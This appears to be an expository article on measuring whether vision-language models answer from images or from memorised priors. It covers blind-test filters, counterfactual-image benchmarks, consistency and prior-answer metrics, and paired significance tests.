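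Cleaning changed which models ranked second and third on two of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, however, the new gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro is about five questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that were not included in the procedure.

Repeated trials reduce the effect of lucky guesses. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies such a filter to legal multiple-choice questions. It shows a model only the four answer options, in eight shuffled orders, and rejects a question if the model picks the correct option at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, when fewer than one would be expected from random guessing. Repetition doesn't remove luck completely, because a model that always prefers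 the longest option will answer correctly in all eight trials whenever that option happens to be correct.

Designers can also average over several models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question if a group of models' average score on it is at least two-thirds without the image. This filter and another for questions that every model answers correctly together removed 30% of the 386,324 questions in 43 benchmarks.

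Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, rewrote many such questions for a benchmark on Polish language and culture instead of discarding them. They ran one check with the question but no image, and another with the image and answer options but no question. The second check catches options that are too easy to eliminate, such as three animals that don't appear in the picture.

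Some filters replace the image with a description. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one model write a detailed caption for each picture and another answer the question five times from the caption. They removed the question if at least three answers were correct. This is stricter than a blind test, and it removes questions that depend on the picture. For example, a caption that mentions a green banana is enough to answer a question about the banana's colour, but the first model needed the picture to write that caption. The filter suits Yan and colleagues' purpose of studying whether models benefit from drawing on pictures as they reason, but it would be a poor way to choose questions for testing whether models notice an edited colour.

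Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, checked each question with the image alone, the text alone and both together. Each item pairs a picture and a caption with a four-option question. In one, the caption identifies the scene in a painting as the abduction of Helen, and the question asks for the colour of a flag on the ship's mast, which the caption doesn't mention. They kept an item as dependent on the image only if a model answered correctly with the image alone and with both inputs, but wrongly with the caption alone. For items dependent on the text, they applied the same rule with the image and caption swapped.

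These checks removed 74.5% of the candidates. A second model agreed with the results for 94% of a sample of 240 items, and two people found that about 97% of another 250 could be answered from only the intended input. Because the image is known to be sufficient, if a model answers correctly from it and then fails when the researchers add the caption, the caption must have caused the failure. This happened on 3.4% of such items for InternVL3-8B and 13.6% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

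### Benchmarks with low blind scores

At least one recent benchmark is hard to answer blind. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about things that pictures and videos imply but don't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%. The model answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts, and most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers.

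The contrast with the Mirage experiments is partly due to the answer format. Guo and colleagues' questions have no answer options, so a guess is rarely right, whereas guessing alone scores 25% on MMMU-Pro. The 6.6% and GPT-5.1's 47.9% are therefore not directly comparable, although the difference is too large to come from the format alone.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMLENS*, got even lower blind scores on questions about long conversations that include pictures. They replaced names in the text with phrases such as "the bridge shown in" the picture, so that only the picture identified the bridge. They also gave GPT-5.1 each question alone and removed those it could answer from general knowledge. On 634 of the remaining questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% with the relevant text and pictures and 1.7% without the pictures. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 89.4% to 1.9%.

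### What a blind test can miss

A model may behave differently without an input just because the situation is unusual. An inference model trained on pairs of sentences, for instance, has never labelled a hypothesis alone. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoided this problem by replacing the premise with one from another example, such as "The dog barked." An unrelated premise should make the label neutral, so they counted how often the swap changed a model's answer on pairs it had labelled as entailment or contradiction.

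Models' reliance on one input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swaps when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its ordinary test accuracy rose. But unrelated pairs are unusual, and a model could pass this test by checking whether the two sentences share a topic. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises stay on topic, so they test more of what the task requires.

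A model that scores low without the visual input can also learn to score higher from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. Without images or videos, the language model Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos. Brown and colleagues then trained it on four-fifths of each benchmark's questions and answers, still without the visual input, and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every question. Its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Similar training added little on MMMU, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o's correct answers therefore probably come from general knowledge rather than regularities in the benchmark.

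A model that sees only one input cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on both. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial example by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis. When the premise contains A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. When it contains C, D means entailment, B contradiction and F neutral. A third premise word completes the pattern, so each code word occurs equally often with every label. A model that sees only one sentence therefore can't use its code word to predict the label, but a model that sees both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

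They also found a weaker pattern of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. One of those errors was on the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", where the added noun was "camera". With that noun, the model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

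The shortcut can also lie within the image. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven VLMs on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Without images, the models scored between 50% and 57%, close to chance, so POPE passes a blind test. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the object's pixels in photographs that contained it, the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time, though the black outline may have helped them. When an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, six of the models answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. Unless many of these edits failed, the models were often inferring the object from the rest of the scene, for example a baseball glove from a baseball field. A blind test cannot detect this shortcut because it removes the whole scene as well as the object.

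## Scoring pairs of factual and counterfactual versions

A model that answers both versions of an input can get both right, only the factual one, only the counterfactual one, or neither. Out of *N* pairs, let *b* be the number with both answers right, *f* the number with only the factual answer right, and *c* the number with only the counterfactual answer right. The main scores are then:

- factual accuracy = (*b* + *f*) / *N*
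- counterfactual accuracy = (*b* + *c*) / *N*
- accuracy drop = factual accuracy − counterfactual accuracy = (*f* − *c*) / *N*
- contrast consistency = *b* / *N*
- prior-answer rate = (counterfactual versions on which the model gives the prior answer) / *N*

The accuracy drop is a net figure, because each pair in *c* cancels one in *f*. It can also be small because a model does badly on the factual versions. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs on 300 pairs of generated images, such as hands with five and six fingers. On yes/no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a drop of −2.7 points, but its accuracy on the factual images, 87.7%, was the lowest of the eight. Dividing the drop by factual accuracy to get a relative drop doesn't solve this problem.

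The wording of the questions may have contributed. One was "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", and the answer for the ordinary image is "yes" in all the printed examples. A model that tends to say "no" will lose points on ordinary images and gain them on altered ones, while one that tends to say "yes" will look as if it relies on prior knowledge. Reversing half the questions would balance out both tendencies.

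The prior-answer rate shows whether the errors are the ones a shortcut would produce. It adds no information on yes/no questions, because every wrong answer to a counterfactual version is the prior answer, so the rate equals 1 minus counterfactual accuracy. Chen and colleagues use four-option questions and instead report the share of errors that are the prior answer. That share can be misleading for an accurate model. If a model makes ten errors on 300 altered images and nine are the prior answer, the share is 90%, but the prior-answer rate is only 3%.

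Contrast consistency measures how often the model answers both versions of a pair correctly, with no credit for getting only one right. It therefore doesn't distinguish a model that repeats the prior answer from one that gets the factual version wrong.

### How the accuracies limit consistency

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 factual versions right and 50 of their counterfactual versions right. It can get both versions right in at most 50 pairs. If all ten factual versions it gets wrong belong to pairs whose counterfactual version it gets right, it gets both right in only 40 pairs. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right, is therefore between 40% and 50%.

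| Outcome | Highest consistency | Lowest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 40 |
| Only the factual version right | 40 | 50 |
| Only the counterfactual version right | 0 | 10 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 |

Consistency is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative). With accuracies of 90% and 50%, it must be between 40% and 50%, so it can add little to the accuracies themselves. It would be much more informative with 70% on both versions, where it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

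Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose relative consistency, a measure that takes accuracy into account. It is the share of all possible ways of distributing a model's correct answers among the pairs that give a consistency no higher than the model's. The measure treats all versions as equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. It also uses only the total number of correct answers. For a total of 140 out of 200, as in the example, it allows for consistencies of up to 70%, although the model's counterfactual accuracy rules out anything above 50%. A low relative consistency may therefore just reflect a large drop in accuracy.

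### What guessing would score

Random guessing produces no accuracy drop on average, but it affects the other scores. The table gives the expected percentages for several simple rules, assuming the prior answer is always right for the factual version and wrong for the counterfactual one.

| Rule | Factual accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Prior-answer rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
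| Guess, yes/no | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Guess, four options | 25 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Rule out two of four options, then guess | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Always give the prior answer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The third rule applies when the options include both the factual and the counterfactual answer, as in CDH-Bench. A model that rules out the other two options as implausible and guesses between these will choose the factual answer half the time, even if it has no preference for it.

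Chance consistency also falls as groups get larger. With *m* options and *k* versions in a group, a model guessing at random gets the whole group right with probability 1/*m*^*k*. For three versions of a yes/no question, this is 12.5%.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues made consistency a central measure in 2020, when they built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, edited examples from its test set. One dataset, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. In one example, the sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face. The editors made the sentence false by changing the dogs in it to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They also replaced photographs with others from the web. A new sentence took about 30 seconds and a new photograph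 about two minutes. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits.

They then tested models that were at or near the state of the art at the time, trained only on the original data. The scores below are percentages, but the measure varies by dataset, such as F1 for DROP and Quoref and the share of correct attachments for UD English. The last column shows how many points lower people scored on the edited examples than on the originals.

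| Dataset | Task | Original | Contrast | Consistency | Human fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | not tested |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | not tested |
| UD English | Find what a phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested |
| PERSPECTRUM | Tell if an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 1.2 |
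| DROP | Answer numerical questions about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Quoref | Work out who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 6.8 |
| ROPES | Apply a described cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | not tested |

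The drop in the models' scores ranged from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. To find out whether the edited examples were harder, members of the research team who had not written the examples took four of the tests. They answered at least 100 original examples per dataset and one edited version of each. Their scores fell much less than the models' did, but on Quoref they fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1. Some of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore be due to harder questions.

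Consistency is far below accuracy on most of the datasets, partly because a model must get every answer in a set right for the set to count. NLVR2 has about two edits per original, so each set requires roughly three correct answers. If the model's errors were independent and all the sets were the same size, accuracies of 76.4% on the originals and 61.1% on the edits would give a consistency of about 27%, close to the actual 30.1%. BoolQ has nearly five edits per original, and the same calculation gives about 17%, far below the actual 59.0%, so the BoolQ model's errors must have been concentrated in certain sets. Because set sizes differ, consistency is not directly comparable across datasets.

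The parser tested on UD English showed the opposite pattern. It had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser's consistency was 17.3%, but it would have been about 30% if its errors had been independent. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser usually picks the same word even when the rest of the phrase changes, which makes it right on one version and wrong on the other. Johnson and Marasović calculated a relative consistency close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model, although the two models' ordinary consistencies are nearly the same.

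Labelling the edits by type can show where a model fails. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model's F1 was 67.5% on edits that added a reasoning step, 53.2% on those that reversed part of the question's meaning (for example, from "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3% on those that changed the order of events. Many original DROP questions follow the order of the passage, so the low score on reordered events is consistent with a shortcut based on that order.

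The chow-dog set shows why passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that checked the animals' species, number and colour but ignored "face to face" would judge the original sentence and all three edited versions correctly, though another edit could reveal that it ignored the phrase. Adding a version to a set can lower consistency but never raise it, so Gardner and colleagues describe performance on a contrast set as an upper bound on how well a model follows the correct rule near the original example.

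### Estimating how often a model uses the prior answer

A simple calculation can turn the two accuracies into an estimate of how often a model relies on the shortcut. Suppose that it gives the prior answer with probability *p*, and otherwise reads the evidence and answers correctly with probability *a*. The prior answer is right for a factual version and wrong for a counterfactual one, so:

- factual accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*
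- counterfactual accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p*, so the accuracy drop is the estimated rate of shortcut use. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 50%, *p* is 40%. The model reads the evidence in the other 60% of cases. All of its correct counterfactual answers come from those cases, so it gets 50/60, or 83%, of them right.

This estimate assumes that *p* and *a* are the same for both versions. If the evidence is harder to read in the counterfactual version, the drop will overestimate *p*. A model that never used the prior answer would have the same scores if it read factual versions with 90% accuracy and counterfactual ones with 50%. If *a* can differ between the versions, any *p* from 0 to 50% fits the two accuracies in the example.

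The prior-answer rate provides a partial check. It includes every use of the shortcut, plus any misreadings that happen to match the prior answer, so under these assumptions it should be at least as large as the drop. On the four-option counting questions of CDH-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini was right on 91 of 100 ordinary images and 43 of 100 altered ones, a drop of 48 points, but it gave the prior answer for only 38 altered images. So at least ten points of the drop must have another cause, perhaps that unusual numbers of parts are harder to count.

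Psychologists have used similar estimates for decades. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, when the word itself names either the same colour or a different one. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, recounts how Lindsay and Jacoby applied Jacoby's "process dissociation procedure" to this task. They used accuracy on matching and conflicting trials to estimate the influence of the word and the colour separately. In one experiment, the word estimate was 0.56 when most trials were matching and 0.30 when most were conflicting, while the colour estimate hardly changed (0.84 and 0.88). This suggests that the two estimates measure different things.

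A tester could look for a similar separation in a VLM by blurring the images, which should lower *a* but leave *p* unchanged. *p* may also depend on the test itself, as the word estimate did. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that VLMs averaged 85.2% and 56.7% accuracy on Stroop-like tasks. From these accuracies, the formulas would give a *p* of 28.5% and an *a* of 79%.

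Balota notes that the assumptions behind Jacoby's method remain controversial. The method treats its two estimates as independent, but critics found correlations between them. The method also requires each process to work the same way in both conditions, and so does the calculation for VLMs.

### Paired significance tests

A small drop may be due to chance. McNemar's test compares *f* with *c* and ignores the pairs in which the model got both versions right or both wrong. If the edit made no difference on average, the remaining pairs would tend to split evenly between *f* and *c*. The test statistic is

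*z* = (*f* − *c*) / √(*f* + *c*),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose two models each score 70% on 100 factual versions and 63% on their counterfactual versions. For the first model, *f* is 9 and *c* is 2, so *z* is 2.11 and the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the edit made no difference) is 0.035. For the second, *f* is 27 and *c* is 20, so *z* is 1.02 and the p-value is 0.31. Both models drop seven points, but only the first model's drop is statistically significant. Readers can't calculate *z* if a tester publishes only the two accuracies.

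With so few pairs, the version of the test also matters. For the split of 9 to 2, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.065 and the "mid-p" version gives 0.039. The mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.7% instead of the intended 5%. The formula above sometimes exceeded 5%, but by at most 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the formula at detecting real differences.

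Pairing also affects the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which reduces the error because models tend to find the same questions hard. Pairing may not reduce the error when one model answers two versions of each question, since a shortcut can make it right on one version where it is wrong on the other. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 50%, the 95% margin around the 40-point drop is about 10 points if consistency is 50%, but 13 points if it is 40%. A calculation that ignored the pairing would give 11 points in both cases.

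### Several edits of one original

These tests assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same original are not. If a tester recolours the banana in one photograph five times, a model that cannot find the banana may fail all five pairs. The five pairs also share one factual version, so a single mistake on it counts five times.

Suppose each of 100 originals has five edits, giving 500 pairs. For 12 originals, the model is right on the factual version and wrong on all five edits. For five others, it is wrong on the factual version and right on all five edits. For each of the remaining 83, its answers are all right or all wrong. McNemar's test on the 500 pairs compares 60 pairs with 25 and gives a *z* of 3.8, which is highly significant. But the five pairs from each original all give the same result, so the test should compare 12 originals with five, which gives a *z* of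 1.7 and is not significant.

In practice, edits of one original rarely all have the same outcome. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a correction by Durkalski and colleagues for such cases. The study compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers, so each family contributed more than one pair. For each original *k* with *n*ₖ edits, the corrected test calculates *d*ₖ = (*f*ₖ − *c*ₖ)/*n*ₖ. It then uses

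χ² = (Σ*d*ₖ)² / Σ*d*ₖ²,

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. In the example, it gives 7²/17, or 2.9.

Miller gives a similar correction for margins of error. For every two questions in the same group, or cluster, it adds the product of their deviations from the average. In real results on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with each problem in several languages.

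Another option is a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative model that gives each cluster its own random effect. This approach assumes that questions are equally related in every cluster, so it is less suitable when some originals have nearly identical edits and others have varied ones.

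### Dividing one prediction between image and text

All of these scores describe a model's answers to many inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which instead estimates how much the image and the text each contributed to a single prediction. The method first searches for small edits to the image and text that together change the model's prediction. Unlike the counterfactual versions discussed so far, these edits don't have to change the correct answer.

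The method then runs the model on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. For each, it records the log-odds of the original prediction, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability the model gives that prediction. The table shows an invented example.

| Image | Text | Log-odds of the original prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4 |
| Original | Edited | 1 |
| Edited | Original | 0 |
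| Edited | Edited | −1 |

Restoring only the original image raises the log-odds from −1 to 1, so the image contributes 2. Restoring only the text raises them from −1 to 0, so the text contributes 1. Restoring both raises them by 5, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate contributions. This extra 2 is the interaction, which depends on having the original image and text together. The image accounts for 40% of the total increase, the text for 20% and the interaction for 40%.

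Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose behaviour they controlled. Each input paired a picture of a digit with a text containing a number. One classifier had learned to report the digit in the picture, and another the number in the text. The method identified the correct modality for all 100 inputs tested with each classifier, and gave that modality an average share of about 88%.

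They also planted shortcuts by adding a hospital's mark to the image in 6% of a set of X-ray studies, as a sign of the label "abnormal". The image's average share was 19% for studies without the mark and 78% for those in which the classifier followed it. The method flags predictions whose shares are unusual for the model. At one setting, it flagged every tested case with a planted image shortcut and none without a shortcut, but there were at most 15 cases of each kind. An earlier method, InterSHAP, distinguished the cases about equally well, but the new method's edits also show what the model relied on. In one case, removing the hospital's mark changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal".

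A large image share doesn't show that the model used the right part of the image, since the hospital's mark is in the image too. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss common shortcuts, because it looks for unusual predictions. If a VLM answered "yellow" from the question alone for nearly every banana, the large text share would not be unusual for that model.

The method requires the probabilities of the possible answers but no access to the model's internals, so it can work with some commercial models. The researchers applied it to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. The text's average share rose from 30% for the cases with the shortest descriptions to 53% for those with the longest, while the image's fell from 42% to 16%. The model may have underused the photographs when the text was longer,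 or the longer descriptions may have contained more of the relevant evidence.

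## How far current vision-language models fall on counterfactual images

VLMs lose accuracy on nearly every test that alters a familiar subject. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to almost all of their accuracy, depending on the model, the edit and the question. Some of the lowest scores come from VLMBias, a benchmark that *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Its images show well-known things with one detail changed, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes.

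### One changed detail

Some earlier tests put the expected answer into the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Vo and colleagues used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" To check that the models knew the subjects, they first asked about 66 unaltered pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question correctly. On the altered pictures, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the prior answer. The table shows both percentages for each task.

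| Task | Change | Correct | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the answer | 50.9 | 49.1 |
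| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The 17.05% average slightly overstates how well the models did because it includes the illusion task. That task's questions have yes/no answers, and the well-known answer is correct for the half of the illusions that are in their original form. Without the task, average accuracy is 11.4% and the prior-answer rate is 80.1%.

The grids test a different shortcut, because the researchers invented the patterns and no model could have memorised them. The "prior answer" for a grid is the number of marks that would fit the surrounding cells. Models gave this answer less often than they gave remembered facts about animals or flags, but still in 43.5% of cases.

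Perfect scores on the unaltered pictures show that the models had learned the usual numbers, but don't show that they could count. A model can answer that a Go board has 19 lines in each direction without counting them. On boards with a line added or removed, all five models scored 0%. They may have answered without using the picture, or they may have been unable to count so many lines and given the number they had learned instead.

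The evidence is stronger for animals, which have few legs. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, they were right half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so a quick glance produces the same kind of error in people. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74.4% on the altered animals, so the extra legs were visible enough for at least one VLM to count.

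The five main models also failed when Vo and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about all the subjects, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were always right about the original images but right about only 25.1% of the altered ones, about half the 50% expected from guessing.

### Counting a few parts

Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the numbers in CounterCount small, so that difficulty in counting would explain less of the result. Its 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles, buildings and logos. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna (released in July 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026).

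Each question had four options, including the usual number and the number in the altered picture. The models' average accuracy fell 42.1 points, from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

The human scores come from the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. Their scores show that the altered pictures are clear, but don't fairly measure how an unprepared person would do.

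Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open-weight models. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, the text a model can generate to work through a problem before it answers. People often use these models with reasoning on, so the scores may understate their usual accuracy. Neither commercial model is among the strongest of late 2026.

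### How much of the drop is the prior answer

On the altered pictures, the models averaged 49.5% correct answers, 39.1% prior answers and 11.4% other errors. The prior answer made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, so most of the failures were not random miscounts.

However, the simple mixture estimate doesn't fit these figures, because under it the prior-answer rate would be at least as large as the accuracy drop. Accuracy dropped by 42.1 points and the prior-answer rate was 39.1%, so at least three points of the drop must have another cause. When the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option, the gap between the two was almost five points, with a drop of 44.1 points and a prior-answer rate of 39.3%.

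Some of the prior answers may also be miscounts that happened to match the usual number. The models chose the two remaining wrong options in 11.4% of answers, or 5.7% each. If miscounts produced the prior answer equally often, about 33% of the answers would come from the shortcut. When the models didn't use the shortcut, they would have read 87% of the ordinary pictures and 74% of the altered ones correctly. On these assumptions, the shortcut explains about 33 of the 42 points, and greater difficulty with the altered pictures explains the other nine.

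The true share could be even lower, because many edits change the number by only one, and a model that miscounts by one is then especially likely to give the usual number.

### Missing parts and extra parts

Models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. In CounterCount, the prior-answer rate was 64–67% for pictures with parts removed, such as an animal with three legs, and 22–36% for pictures with parts added, such as a cat with three tails. A plausible reason is that one part of an object often hides another in photographs, so someone who sees three legs of a horse can usually assume a fourth. However, the people in the study rarely made this mistake, and the researchers had checked that the edited area was visible.

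Models can also miss an added part. Every altered animal in VLMBias had one extra leg, and the 2025 models still gave the usual number 94% of the time. CounterCount includes larger additions, such as a giraffe with five heads, and tests newer models, so it is hard to tell whether the size of the addition or the choice of models matters more.

Accuracy on CounterCount's altered pictures also fell as the correct count rose, from 69% for a count of two to 20% for counts of seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline. A model that has trouble counting to eight can still answer correctly that a spider has eight legs, so its poor counting doesn't show up on ordinary pictures.

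Results also varied by subject. Accuracy was 20% for altered bugs and 82% for altered houses, and the prior-answer rates were 73% and 9%, respectively. This fits the idea that a strong expectation causes the error, since insects always have six legs but a cottage may have one chimney or three.

### Differences between domains

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares five domains in a benchmark called PriVE-Bench. The first four are objects missing an expected part, counting, altered logos and patterns on fashion items, and "industry", which covers common objects with unusual attributes.

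The fifth uses MRI brain scans. MRI can record the same slice in several ways, which give tissues different brightness. The researchers took the tumour area from one type of scan and put it into another, and models had to detect the mismatch.

The table gives percentages for GPT-5 and average accuracy for all eight models.

| Domain | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, altered | GPT-5, prior answer | All models, ordinary | All models, altered |
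|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 | 84.2 | 52.8 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 29.5 |
| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 14.5 | 85.7 | 53.9 |
| Brain scans | 60.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 | 53.4 | 34.6 |

GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of the altered counting items and 85.1% of the altered industry items, so its 46.7% average is a poor guide to its accuracy on either. Gemma-3-27B did much worse than GPT-5 on the altered industry items, scoring 21.6%, though it scored 86.4% on the ordinary versions.

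GPT-5 scored 12.5 points higher on the altered industry items than on the ordinary ones. The mixture estimate can't explain this, since it would require a negative rate of shortcut use. The prompts may be responsible, because Sun and colleagues stated the usual fact before asking the question, to test whether models would still answer from the picture. This could have made GPT-5 more likely to reject the usual answer even when it was correct, although some of the ordinary questions may have been harder. On other items, the reminder may have pulled models towards the usual answer, which would make PriVE-Bench a harsher test than one with neutral questions.

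The brain scans provide little evidence about shortcuts. The models averaged only 53.4% accuracy on the unaltered scans, so many of them could barely do the task.

The effect of the domain also varies by model. CDH-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, covers unusual numbers of parts, attributes (such as a blue banana) and relations (such as a mouse hunting a cat). The table shows the accuracy of five of the eight models tested on the four-option questions, first for ordinary images and then for altered ones.

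| Model | Attributes | Counting | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 / 84 | 80 / 79 | 94 / 82 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94 / 76 | 96 / 75 | 97 / 73 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 94 / 54 | 88 / 71 | 93 / 69 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 / 69 | 93 / 47 | 95 / 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 / 58 | 90 / 48 | 97 / 71 |

Which kind of edit is hardest depends on the model and the measure. Kimi K2.5 lost 46 points on counting and 25 on attributes, while Doubao Seed 1.8 lost 17 on counting and 40 on attributes. Chen and colleagues conclude that counting is the most persistent source of losses, especially on questions with four options. Across all eight models, accuracy on altered images is lowest for counting, at 62%. But the average drop is larger for attributes (29 points) than for counting (26), because the models also make more mistakes when they count ordinary things. On the yes/no questions, the drop is largest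 for relations (20 points).

The drop in accuracy also depends on the form of the question. The individual scores average out to a drop of 16.4 points on yes/no questions and 25.7 on four-option questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the prior answer being listed among the options. However, their yes/no questions also mentioned both possibilities, and accuracy has less room to fall on those questions because a guess is right more often with two answers than with four.

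GPT-5.4's counting results show the limits of the mixture estimate more clearly than CounterCount does. Its accuracy dropped by 42 points, but it gave the prior answer for only 28% of the altered images, which leaves at least 14 points for other causes. On attributes, its accuracy dropped by 39 points and it gave the prior answer for 37%. A shortcut could explain nearly all of the loss on attributes but only two-thirds of the loss on counting. The edits themselves may account for this difference, because adding a finger makes the fingers harder to count, while recolouring a banana doesn't make its colour harder to see.

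### Hiding the familiar context

If a model recognises an animal and then recalls its number of legs, making the animal harder to recognise should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the photographs in VLMBias and redrew the diagrams without their usual surroundings. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the prior-answer rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

Without the familiar context, the models gave the usual number less often, but correct answers replaced only about half of those lost. Other errors rose from about 7% of answers to 27%.

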